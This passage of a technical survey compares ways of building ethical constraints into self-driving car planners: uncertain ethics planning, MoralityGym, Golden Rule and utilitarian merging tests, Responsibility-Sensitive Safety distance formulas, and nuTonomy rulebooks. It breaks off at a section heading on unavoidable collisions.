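In this model, entering a forbidden state causes harm and leaving it prevents harm. A car caught in a crowd at 45 mph should therefore slow down at once, a requirement the 2021 rule could not express. The model represents a duty as a set of state-action pairs, such as driving at low speed in heavy traffic, and the car neglects its duties as little as possible. But the model has no tolerance threshold, so a developer cannot specify that one violation per trip is acceptable. All moral values count equally, and the team leaves a hierarchy among them to future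 work. Because avoiding harm always takes priority over travel time, a one-in-a-million chance of a crowd would still slow the car to 35 mph on an empty road.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* judges a policy by how the decision would look after each possible outcome. An outcome counts against the policy if, under some moral theory, another policy could have led to something better and was already preferable when the agent decided. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the sum of the probabilities of these outcomes, counted once for each objection, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest sum. Developers can rank the theories or treat them equally.

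In the test case, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some. A delivery will arrive in 200 minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 60 percent chance of dying in every ten minutes, and Carla has a 10 percent chance if he takes hers. The planner chooses theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109, if Hal's and Carla's wellbeing count equally, but it chooses waiting if Carla's wellbeing comes first.

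Adding an absolute rule against stealing, ranked equally with the other theories, raises non-acceptability to 0.237, but the planner still chooses theft. The rule would have excluded theft if it had been part of a joint constraint. Replacing the absolute rule with one that allows theft with compensation lowers non-acceptability to 0.147. However, the results list Carla's wellbeing at a lower rank in that run, so compensation may not explain the whole drop.

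The planner can also cap the average time taken to reach a goal and look for the most acceptable policy within that limit. Svegliato's approach instead caps neglect and minimises time. On the sample road, minimising the expected penalty with an average time of at most 231.3 seconds gives the same plan as minimising time with a tolerance of 1. With a time cap, the developer decides how late the car may be, rather than how far it may neglect its duties. The planner would be hard to use for a whole city because its running time can grow exponentially. The test case had only 286 combinations of state and time.

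### Learning to follow ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn to follow ranked norms. The benchmark consists of 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people unless someone intervenes. In one, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three others die instead, or push one bystander into the trolley's path. A *morality chain* ranks the norms, for example by putting "avoid personal harm" above "minimise harm".

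A score from 0 to 1 measures how well a policy follows the chain. It approximates the ranking with weights, here 200 and 1. Pushing the bystander scores 0.004, doing nothing scores 0.995 and pulling the lever scores 0.997, so saving two lives adds only 0.002. The weights don't make the ranking absolute, because saving all five people could outweigh a rise of up to half a percentage point in the chance of pushing someone.

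Rosen and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of morality chain and scenario. An agent trained with a moral cost subtracted from its reward scored highest in all 14. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method that caps the moral cost, came second in 12 and scored below an agent that acts at random in the other two. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training to keep the cost under a cap, scored below the random agent in 13 of the 14.

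This is weak evidence that penalties work better than caps, because the cost subtracted from the winning agent's reward uses the same weights as the score. Caps are also a poor fit for dilemmas. If the trolley will hit someone whatever the agent does, a cap below that harm is impossible to meet, and a higher cap gives the agent no incentive to reduce harm below the cap. The capped agents also had a single limit on the weighted total rather than a separate limit for each norm.

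The table below compares the three limits as Svegliato and colleagues define them. "With memory" means the developer must add past events to the state.

| Requirement | Forbidden states | Tolerance | Exemplar trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a given state | Yes | Only at zero | Yes, if no exemplar risks entering it |
| Ban an action but not the state it leads to | No | Not directly | Yes |
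| Limit average neglect per trip | No | Yes | No |
| Limit neglect on every trip | With memory | At zero, with memory | With memory |
| Respond gradually to small risks | No | Yes | No |
| React to earlier events | With memory | With memory | With memory |
| Rank one violation above any number of others | No | No, only exchange rates | No |
| Guide the car when no policy complies | No | No | No |

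## A limit on what merging costs other drivers

*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, a second paper from 2021, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, sets a tolerance for other drivers' losses instead of for neglected duties. None of the limits in the simulated city measures how much any particular person loses because of the car's driving. The paper's example is a road where two lanes merge into one, as at roadworks. A car with right of way can *allow* a car from the other lane to go first, or *continue* and go first itself.

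The state records the car's lane, its place in the queue, whether it is moving, and how many cars have yet to merge in each lane. A car loses 1 point for every time step before it reaches the single lane, so its value, ignoring discounting, is the negative of its expected wait in time steps. In the model, one lane has an advantage over the other, and moving lanes have an advantage over stationary ones. With no moral limit, the car always continues.

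For a made-up example, suppose that each lane holds two cars, one car gets through per step, and the lanes take turns after the first car's choice. These are the steps until each car merges:

| | Car continues | Car allows |
|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 1 | 2 |
| The car behind it | 3 | 4 |
| First car in the other lane | 2 | 1 |
| Second car in the other lane | 4 | 3 |
| Total for the other three | 9 | 8 |
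| Total for all four | 10 | 10 |

### Three tests and what they require

All three tests use $V_i(x)$, the value for driver $i$ of being in state $x$. In the merging example, Nashed and colleagues assume that other drivers share the car's goal, so they take these values from a car with no moral limit.

Two of the tests also depend on how the car affects others. A *correspondence function* $p_i(s,x)$ gives the probability that driver $i$ is in state $x$ when the car is in state $s$. For example, if the car is at the front of the left lane, nobody else can be there. An *impact function* $f_i(s,s',x,x')$ gives the probability that the car's move from $s$ to $s'$ causes driver $i$ to move from $x$ to $x'$. When the car merges, for example, everyone behind it in its lane moves up one place.

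With these functions, the car can calculate driver $i$'s expected value before it acts, $\hat V_i(s)$, and after it takes action $a$, $\check V_i^a(s)$:

$$\hat V_i(s)=\sum_x p_i(s,x)\,V_i(x),$$

$$\check V_i^a(s)=\sum_x p_i(s,x)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{x'}f_i(s,s',x,x')\,V_i(x').$$

The *Golden Rule* says to treat others as one would want them to treat oneself. As a test, it requires that no driver's expected value fall by more than the tolerance, whatever state $s$ the car is in:

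$$\hat V_i(s)-\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } i.$$

*Act utilitarianism* holds that an act is right if it produces the greatest total well-being. The test adds up the drivers' expected values and requires an action whose total is within the tolerance of the best available:

$$\sum_i\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_i\check V_i^{a}(s)-\tau\quad\text{for every } s.$$

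The *veil of ignorance* comes from John Rawls, who argued that people should choose the principles of a just society as if they didn't know their own place in it. The developer chooses which features of the state to hide, such as the lane. The car's value must then be close to that of any driver whose state differs only in the hidden features:

$$|V^{\pi}(s)-V_i(x)|\le\tau\quad\text{whenever } s \text{ and } x \text{ agree on every other feature}.$$

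This test requires the other drivers' possible states and values, but not the correspondence or impact functions. It does, however, require the car to describe other drivers with features it also uses to describe itself.

In the made-up example, the utilitarian test with a tolerance below 1 requires the car to let the other driver in, because doing so saves the other three drivers one step in total. The Golden Rule permits either action, even at a tolerance of zero. Suppose everyone expected the car to continue, and the driver behind it expected to wait three steps. If the car lets the other driver in, one step passes and she still has three to go. She will arrive a step later than she expected, but the test doesn't count this as a loss, because $\check V$ leaves out the step that has just passed and falls only if her remaining wait gets longer.

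The Golden Rule and utilitarian tests check one action at a time, so each produces a list of permitted actions, as forbidden states do. The tolerance applies afresh to each action, so a car can't use it up over a trip. If five cars in a row each set the same driver back by 0.4 steps, they all pass the Golden Rule test at a tolerance of 0.4, even though she has lost two steps in total.

### The tolerance ranges

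Nashed and colleagues studied behaviour with two places in each lane. They classified each policy by what it did in several key states where the car could choose:

| Test | No policy passes | Always allows | Depends on the state | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | From 3.8 |
| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | From 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with accident risk | Below 0.5 | – | – | From 0.5 |
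| Veil over lane | Below 1.69 | – | – | From 1.69 |
| Veil over moving or stationary | Below 1.5 | – | – | From 1.5 |
| Veil over both | Below 1.78 | – | – | From 1.78 |

The car continues wherever it is permitted to, so the utilitarian thresholds show how much others gain when it lets someone in instead. Letting someone in raises the total by 1.8 in the key state where it helps least and by 3.8 in the one where it helps most. Some policy always passes this test, because one of the available actions must have the highest total. This guarantee has a drawback, since the best action for others may delay the car without limit.

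Even at a tolerance of zero, a car following the Golden Rule doesn't always let others in. In some states, continuing doesn't lower anyone's expected value, so the car continues. The Golden Rule limits each driver's loss rather than the total, so it can permit a large total loss in heavy traffic. If ten drivers each lose 0.4 steps when the car continues, continuing passes the Golden Rule at a tolerance of 0.48, but the total loss of 4 could fail the utilitarian test even at a tolerance of 3.8.

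The veil of ignorance never makes the car let anyone in. The test also covers states in which the car is in the slower lane. Even its best plan there leaves it waiting longer than a driver at the same place in the faster lane, and the test treats that driver's value as fixed, so the car cannot close the gap. If the tolerance is smaller than the largest gap, no policy passes; otherwise, the car may always continue. The figure of 1.69 therefore measures how unequal the two lanes already are. Nashed and colleagues note that the veil can also yield randomised policies, but they report only deterministic ones.

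The model can also include a probability of causing an accident in some states. If it does, and the tolerance is below 0.5, at least one state has no action that keeps the expected loss to every other driver within the limit, so the planner returns no policy. Nashed and colleagues count this as a benefit, because it prompts developers to reconsider whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

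However, raising the tolerance to 0.5 makes the car always continue, as if it had no limit. This is probably because one tolerance covers both delays and accidents. In the version without accidents, a tolerance of 0.48 already permitted continuing everywhere, so a tolerance high enough to accept the unavoidable risk also accepts all the ordinary delays. A separate cap on physical risk would avoid this.

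### Why a looser tolerance may not lower the price

A looser tolerance cannot raise the price of morality under the Golden Rule or utilitarian test, since every action that passed before still passes. But Nashed and colleagues found that the price sometimes stays the same even though the policy changes. The price is the largest loss of value over all states, so improvements in other states don't affect it.

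Suppose that a car may face either of two separate merges, with these made-up costs in steps:

| | Loss to others if the car continues | Delay to the car if it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Merge A | 3 | 4 |
| Merge B | 2 | 1 |

With a tolerance below 2, the car lets others in at both merges, and the price is 4. From 2 to just below 3, it continues at B but still lets others in at A, so the price stays at 4. At 3 or above, it continues at both, and the price falls to zero.

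No value of the tolerance makes the car continue at A and allow at B. This may still be the most sensible policy, because continuing at A saves the car 4 steps for a loss of 3 to others, while continuing at B saves only 1 for a loss of 2. Raising the tolerance permits the less harmful action first, regardless of how much time each action saves. If the car faced both merges on one trip, a cap of 3 on the total loss would make it continue at A and allow at B.

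The Golden Rule and the utilitarian test rank harms differently, so they permit actions in different orders. In the study, the only policy both produced was to always continue.

### A car that doesn't know its effects

Nashed and colleagues also tested what happens when the car has less information about other drivers. They replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with uniform probabilities, which carry no information.

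Without informative impact functions, the car always continued under both tests, even at a tolerance of zero. If the car's model gives every outcome for other drivers the same probability whatever the car does, no action appears worse for them than any other. A developer who leaves out how the car affects people therefore removes the limit, although the software still reports that the policy complies.

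When only the correspondence functions were removed, no policy passed the Golden Rule without a tolerance of at least 60, whereas no tolerance had been needed before. The utilitarian car always continued only once the tolerance reached 23.43.

Using this knowledge also takes a lot of computation. With seven places per lane, the features of the state have 1,792 possible combinations. If the car counts 13 other drivers, the paper's formulas give an upper bound of about 125 million operations to build the constraints for a veil over one feature, and about 800 trillion for the Golden Rule. The actual times were much shorter than these bounds suggest, because most changes of state have zero probability and the program can skip them.

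### Who counts as affected

The *moral community* is the set of individuals whose welfare an ethical decision must take into account. At a merge, it could include cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers, emergency vehicles and even businesses that depend on the road. In the study, it includes only other vehicles within a certain distance, which leaves out construction workers even when the lane is closed for their work.

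The utilitarian result also depends on leaving out the car itself. In the made-up example, allowing is better by one step for the other three drivers, but the two choices tie if the sum includes the car. The same is true for a queue of any length if one car gets through per step whatever the order, because the total wait is then fixed and the others gain exactly what the car loses. Utilitarians normally count the person who acts, so the car in the study may allow merging more often because its own wait is left out. That need not be the whole explanation, since the study's model favours moving lanes and the order may therefore affect the total.

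If a driver is left out of the Golden Rule test, that driver loses protection but the others keep theirs. Under the utilitarian test, the omission changes the total and may change how the car treats everyone.

Nashed and colleagues think developers should decide whose interests count by meeting the people affected, with help from social scientists. They consider survey results from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about crash dilemmas, too general for this purpose. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023), Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett say it is an open research question which stakeholders a model represents, and that they know of no research on how developers design such models.

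### What four cars can't show about congestion

Nashed and colleagues say that two places per lane capture the same decision-making nuance as a very long queue. They solved larger versions, with up to 14 cars, just to measure computing time. The two-place version may be enough to show how the tests differ, but it leaves out much of what happens in a real traffic jam.

As described, the model has no new cars joining the queue, so when each lane has two places, a car that always lets others in waits for at most two of them. On a busy road where the other lane keeps filling up, that car would never merge, and neither would the cars behind it.

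Real queues also change how many cars get through. *Dynamic Zipper Merge for Work Zones* (Vaughan, Cline and colleagues, 2026) studied freeway lane closures in North Carolina. At one site, it estimated that the open lane carried 1,822 cars an hour before stop-and-go traffic set in and 1,643 afterwards. At the higher rate, all 14 cars in the largest version of the model would get through in about 28 seconds.

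Vaughan and colleagues contrast this drop of 9.8 percent with the 13.4 percent that the standard American manual assumes for a conventional merge. The comparison is shaky, because the average gap they list for stop-and-go traffic, 2.33 seconds, gives only 1,545 cars an hour, a drop of about 15 percent. But a drop of any size means the total wait isn't fixed. A car that brakes hard to let someone in could delay a long line of drivers if it helps start stop-and-go traffic.

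The best way to merge also depends on traffic volume. At ten of the sites, electronic signs directed drivers to use both lanes and take turns at the merge point when traffic was heavy, and to merge conventionally when it was light. Crash rates there were 1.43 times their level before construction, compared with 2.58 times at sites with only conventional merging. The 2.58 figure comes from five sites with fewer than 210 days of construction in total. Vaughan and colleagues excluded a sixth, where the crash rate rose to more than 11 times its earlier level.

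Many of the people at risk in such queues are at the back, where drivers may not expect stopped traffic. A moral community limited to nearby vehicles could leave them out.

Human drivers also respond to what other cars do. The North Carolina report describes earlier observations of drivers straddling the centre line to stop others from passing them in the closing lane. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are close together. In the model, autonomous cars choose lanes to reduce everyone's total delay, while human drivers choose the fastest lane for themselves. As the share of autonomous cars grows, total delay falls only at certain thresholds and otherwise stays flat.

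This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a few considerate cars may achieve nothing if human drivers adjust to them. The merging study can't test this because it fixes the other drivers' values before the car chooses.

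## A minimum safe distance with a required response

The models so far contain no distances in metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, sets how far a car must stay from the vehicles around it and what it must do when the distance becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They wanted a mathematical version of the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. It formalises five common-sense rules:

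1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and never take it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The Mobileye team wanted a proof because road testing is too slow. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

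In RSS, a state is *dangerous* if two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close along the road, but the state is not dangerous as long as each keeps to its lane. A dangerous state works like a forbidden state, except that other drivers can put a car in one. A rule requiring zero probability of entering a dangerous state would be useless, because on any wide highway other cars can surround a car and crash into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could obey such a rule only by staying in the parking lot.

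### Deriving the following distance

Suppose one car follows another, and the car in front brakes at its maximum rate, $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The following car responds after a time $\rho$, and in the worst case it accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ until then. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the least braking that RSS requires of it. The distance between the cars must be large enough for both to stop without touching.

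If the following car starts at speed $v_r$, it travels $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ before it brakes. It is then going at $v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and its braking distance is the square of that speed divided by twice its braking rate. The car in front starts at speed $v_f$ and moves forward while it brakes, so its own braking distance comes off the total:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

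The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the car in front, the distances are:

| | Both cars at 30 m/s | Both cars at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Following car, before it brakes | 15.38 m | 5.38 m |
| Following car, while braking | 124.03 m | 16.53 m |
| Car in front, while braking | −56.25 m | −6.25 m |
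| Minimum distance | 83.16 m | 15.66 m |

The formula compares only the starting and stopping positions. This is enough if the following car brakes more gently than the car in front, since the gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. It can fail if the following car brakes harder. If the two braking rates above are swapped, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero at 30 m/s, but the following car needs about 2.4 m because it gets closer to the car in front before its stronger brakes take effect. Developers should watch for this because the Mobileye team suggests a higher braking rate for robotic cars than for human drivers.

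*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof, to confirm that the rule for movement along the lane prevents collisions. A planner can also enforce the rule directly because, as Manas and colleagues point out, a safe following distance is an inequality that the planned trajectory must satisfy.

### What a car must do in a dangerous state

The required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. When one car is following another, this is the distance along the road. After the response time, the following car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. The car in front must not brake harder than 8 m/s².

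When a car cuts in, the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe. Both cars must then stop moving sideways towards each other. A car keeping to its lane already does this, so in practice only the car cutting in has to change what it is doing. Under RSS, a car is *responsible* for a collision if it didn't respond as required.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all cars respond properly. A collision can happen only in a dangerous state, and the required responses prevent collisions from the moment a state becomes dangerous until it is safe again. The same argument then applies to each later dangerous state in the trip.

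Not every driver will respond properly, so RSS also requires the autonomous car to make an evasive manoeuvre, if one is available, when the other car fails to respond. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision and restore a safe distance, assuming the other driver keeps doing the same thing. It must also respect the car's obligations to every other vehicle.

Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s and keeps exactly 83 m away. A third car, 5 m long and travelling at the same speed, cuts into the middle of the gap. The first car is then only 39 m behind the third car, through no fault of its own. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the distance is safe again after about 1.3 seconds, when it has slowed to just under 25 m/s. It can return to 30 m/s only as the gap grows back to 83 m.

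RSS therefore supplies the instruction that a list of forbidden states lacks. Its required responses to several cars also can't conflict, because each response limits how fast the car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. They could conflict if RSS also required the car to speed up when another approached too fast from behind, because it might have to brake for a car in front at the same time.

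### Large gaps in dense traffic

RSS hardly affects a car in light traffic, because the car ahead is usually more than 83 m away, but in dense traffic it limits how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum distance calculated above, a lane carries about 1,225 cars an hour at 30 m/s and about 1,740 at 10 m/s. No speed gives much more than 1,740, which is below the 1,822 estimated for the North Carolina work zone.

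Other drivers may cut into such gaps. To cut in at 30 m/s under RSS, a car needs 83 m in front and 83 m behind, so the gap must be 171 m including the car's own length. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,000 lane changes in which human drivers accepted a median gap of about 8 m. The paper also identified 706 cut-ins in front of autonomous cars in Waymo's recordings. A car that obeys RSS in heavy traffic may therefore have to fall back repeatedly, each time opening a new gap that another driver may take.

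A developer can shorten the minimum distance by making less cautious assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers at 30 m/s often keep less than 45 m from the car in front. To bring the minimum down to 45 m, the developer could assume that the car in front never brakes harder than about 4.8 m/s². If that car then brakes at 8 m/s², the following car could hit it at 17 m/s, or about 63 km/h. The developer could instead require the following car to brake at 5.8 m/s² or more, which it might not manage on a wet road.

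At the other extreme, a developer could assume that the car in front might stop instantly. The minimum distance at 30 m/s would then be 139 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say is too long for normal traffic flow. They want RSS to permit agile driving, and they consider a car overcautious if it changes lanes only when no other driver has to adjust.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical driving scenarios, attributes the large distances mainly to the response time and the cautious braking assumptions. With the values used here, the braking assumptions matter more. At 30 m/s, removing the response time reduces the distance from 83 to 56 m, while keeping it and letting both cars brake at 8 m/s² reduces the distance to 21 m.

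Other research from 2025 and 2026 bears on traffic flow only indirectly. *SEIDM* (2026) argues that excessive caution in a different car-following model reduces throughput and worsens congestion in dense urban networks. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies RSS to air taxis and notes that it gives a formal assurance of safety but no guarantee about traffic flow.

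*SafeCast* (2025) predicts how nearby vehicles will move. To make RSS less conservative, it estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their past movements. This adapts the distances to local driving, but emergency braking is rare in ordinary traffic, so the estimates may be too low for the worst case. SafeCast also uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways, which would raise the minimum distance in the example from 83 to 100 m.

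### Reasonable assumptions and IEEE 2846

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values in the formula, because those values determine what drivers may assume about one another. The main standard on such assumptions is IEEE 2846, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account.

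IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains the idea with the example of a driver approaching a pedestrian. The driver could assume the pedestrian might jump into the road at any moment, but people normally use experience to judge what is *reasonably foreseeable*.

The standard covers only assumptions about movement, such as speed and acceleration. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard has no procedure for testing whether a car conforms and doesn't prescribe how the car itself should behave. It also doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe together.

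The last gap matters because the RSS proof requires all cars to share the same limits. Suppose one manufacturer lets its cars brake at up to 10 m/s², while another assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, the second manufacturer's car follows the first's at a distance of 83 m but needs 94 m to stop without hitting it. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car at about 9.5 m/s, even though both manufacturers chose defensible values.

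A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), describes ways to choose and validate the values for a given situation. IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE also lists 2846a-2025, an amendment to the main standard.

### Blame as a moral limit

*Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (Vision Systems Design, 2017) reports that when Mobileye and its parent company Intel announced RSS, they promised a car that would not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". This aim is narrower than preventing as much harm as possible. RSS treats the duty not to cause a crash as strict and the duty to prevent other people's crashes as limited, in line with Ross's ranking of not injuring above helping.

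The second duty is fairly limited. It begins only once the state is dangerous, so RSS doesn't require a car to keep away from a driver who is weaving in the next lane. The evasive manoeuvre must also stay within the ordinary limits on braking and steering. A car that can brake at 10 m/s² may use only 8, because the driver behind relies on that limit. The car may not swerve if doing so would break its obligations to another car, even if swerving would avoid hitting a person and risk only a scraped door, because RSS doesn't compare how bad the two crashes would be.

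The rules for pedestrians show that a car can hit someone without being to blame. Suppose a car has a green light at a crossing and a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement. The car may drive at normal speed, assuming that the pedestrian will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is far enough away to stop, the car must brake. If it is too close to stop and hits the pedestrian, RSS does not hold it responsible.

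A car may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump into the road. Many careful drivers slow down when passing parked cars on a residential street because a child might run out. Regulators could require RSS cars to slow down there too, since the speed a car must expect from hidden road users can vary by place. If that speed is set low, however, a car could hit the child and still comply with RSS. A developer who also wants to reduce crashes that are not the car's fault needs another rule, such as one that gives avoiding them a lower priority than avoiding crashes that are.

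Some crashes have no responsible party. Suppose a driver swerves at the last moment around a stopped car, and the following car hits the stopped car. The following car was entitled to assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead. The driver in front had not done so, but was not involved in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is unclear whom to blame.

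### The rules in the logic of obligation

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined distances and responses with equations, which don't show what follows if the rules are treated as obligations. To find out, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated some of the rules into deontic logic in *Algorithmic Ethics*. They used John Horty's version, in which an agent ought to ensure something if all of its best actions guarantee it. An action is among the best if no alternative is better regardless of what the other agents do.

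Even the first rule has two plausible readings. On one, the car ought to ensure that it doesn't hit the car in front. This obligation disappears once a collision is inevitable. Over a long period, probably no action can guarantee against a collision, so a car would constantly violate the rule in a trivial way. On the other, the car ought to refrain from deliberately ensuring a collision. It can satisfy this by choosing any of its best actions that leaves some chance of avoiding a collision, so a lower-level controller has to prevent the crash.

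Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote the right-of-way rule as an obligation not to proceed unless everyone else has given way. But if a car skids on a wet road and can't help proceeding, then under their logic it becomes obligated to make everyone else give way, even though it has no control over whether they do. They changed the rule so that a car without right of way ought not to proceed. They also gave the drivers as a group an obligation to let someone go, since otherwise they might all wait forever.

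They left out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague to formalise. The short versions of these rules are too vague, but the Mobileye paper also gives exact definitions of an evasive manoeuvre and of what a car may assume about hidden road users. A fuller translation could have started from those definitions.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious objection is that RSS permits a car to help cause crashes between other vehicles. RSS checks the car against each other vehicle separately and does not account for how those vehicles affect one another. A car that brakes repeatedly may make the car behind it brake too, until a third car runs into the second. In the logic they use, failing to refrain from bringing about an accident, when one could have refrained, is the same as bringing it about.

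The objection has force, but the proof covers less than the example. In this logic, an agent deliberately brings about a crash only if its action guarantees the crash whatever anyone else does. Repeated braking doesn't guarantee one, because the third driver could keep a safe distance. Under RSS, that driver would be responsible. The Mobileye paper also defends checking cars in pairs on practical grounds, because considering all the vehicles together would take much more computation and need a different kind of proof. Still, a careful human driver would stop braking needlessly after noticing that it endangered the cars behind, and the pairwise rules don't require this.

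Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested a published highway-driving controller, using software that works out a model's obligations. In the first version, another driver's recklessness could cause a crash at almost any time. The car was obliged to avoid collisions only where it had stayed off the highway, because it could not guarantee avoiding them by itself anywhere else. This agrees with the Mobileye team's remark about the parking lot.

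In a second version, the other driver usually avoided collisions. With a high enough value on yielding, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step when merging. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the values so that refusing to yield was also among the best actions. This change gave the car permission to drive assertively, which RSS is meant to allow, but it also gave the car permission to force its way in and removed the obligation to avoid a collision at the next step.

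## Rulebooks that rank rules over whole trajectories

A *rulebook* ranks trajectories from better to worse instead of sorting them into permitted and forbidden ones. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company. In this version, a trajectory includes the movements of everyone in the scene, so the ranking can take into account what a manoeuvre leads other people to do.

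### How a rule measures a violation

A *rule* is a function $r$ that gives each trajectory $x$ a number $r(x)\ge 0$. Zero means the trajectory complies, and a higher number means a worse violation. Each rule can have its own unit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

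The simplest speed-limit rule scores a trajectory 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Once the car has gone over the limit, this rule gives it no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues therefore prefer to count the time spent above the limit.

A rule that counts only the time spent above the speed limit can rank a higher speed as better. Suppose a more important rule, such as getting an injured passenger to hospital, forces the car on the sample road to exceed the 45 mph limit. It would spend 196.4 seconds above the limit at 55 mph, but only 166.2 seconds at 65 mph. Censi and colleagues also give a version that multiplies the time by the largest excess over the limit. The car then scores 1,964 at 55 mph and 3,323 at 65 mph, so the lower speed correctly ranks as better.

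A rulebook never rules out a trajectory completely, so it has no infeasible case. If every option is terrible, the car picks one that no other option beats. The drawback is that developers can discover an impossible requirement only by reading the violation scores.

### Comparing two trajectories

The rules in a rulebook have an order of priority, which may be incomplete. Two rules can have equal rank, or the rulebook can leave open which matters more. A trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, wherever $x$ does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one:

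$$x\lesssim y\iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is an } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

If every rule has its own rank, trajectories are in *lexicographic* order, like words in a dictionary. The most important rule determines which trajectory ranks higher, and the next rule matters only if there is a tie.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible trajectories:

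| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Avoiding blockage is the most important rule and keeping the path short is the least important. If the rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, *a* is the worst and *c* beats *d* because *c* is shorter. The rulebook then can't be used to compare *b* with *c* or *d*, since *b* is better on lane keeping and *c* and *d* are better on clearance. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because it leaves manufacturers free to decide details that don't matter to whoever writes the rulebook.

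Ranking the two rules determines the order of the trajectories. If lane keeping comes first, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car passes closely while staying in its lane. If clearance comes first, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the lane boundary to leave more room. The nuTonomy planner showed both behaviors when planning a path around a stationary vehicle.

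Either ranking would also let a car pass Goodall's fallen branch. A full rulebook would rank avoiding collisions above both rules, so the car would cross the line only when there is no oncoming traffic.

Unlike a tolerance, a ranking can also make passing one crowd too fast worse than any amount of speeding on empty roads.

### Adding rules without reversing old decisions

At the time, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, and that these would fall into about a dozen priority groups.

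To avoid the wasted work of writing a new rulebook for every country, developers can start from a shared one and refine it in three ways. They can rank two rules that had no ranking, merge rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule below all the others. These changes provably never reverse an earlier verdict that one trajectory is strictly better than another, although adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom can.

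Merging rules brings back some of the difficulties of a single reward. In one experiment, the car had to change lanes near an intersection, and the team merged a rule against late lane changes with a rule against turning too much. The car's path then depended on the weight given to turning, so someone still had to decide how much one rule should count against the other.

Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set those priorities after an informed public debate, and manufacturers to decide the rest.

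### An unavoidable collision

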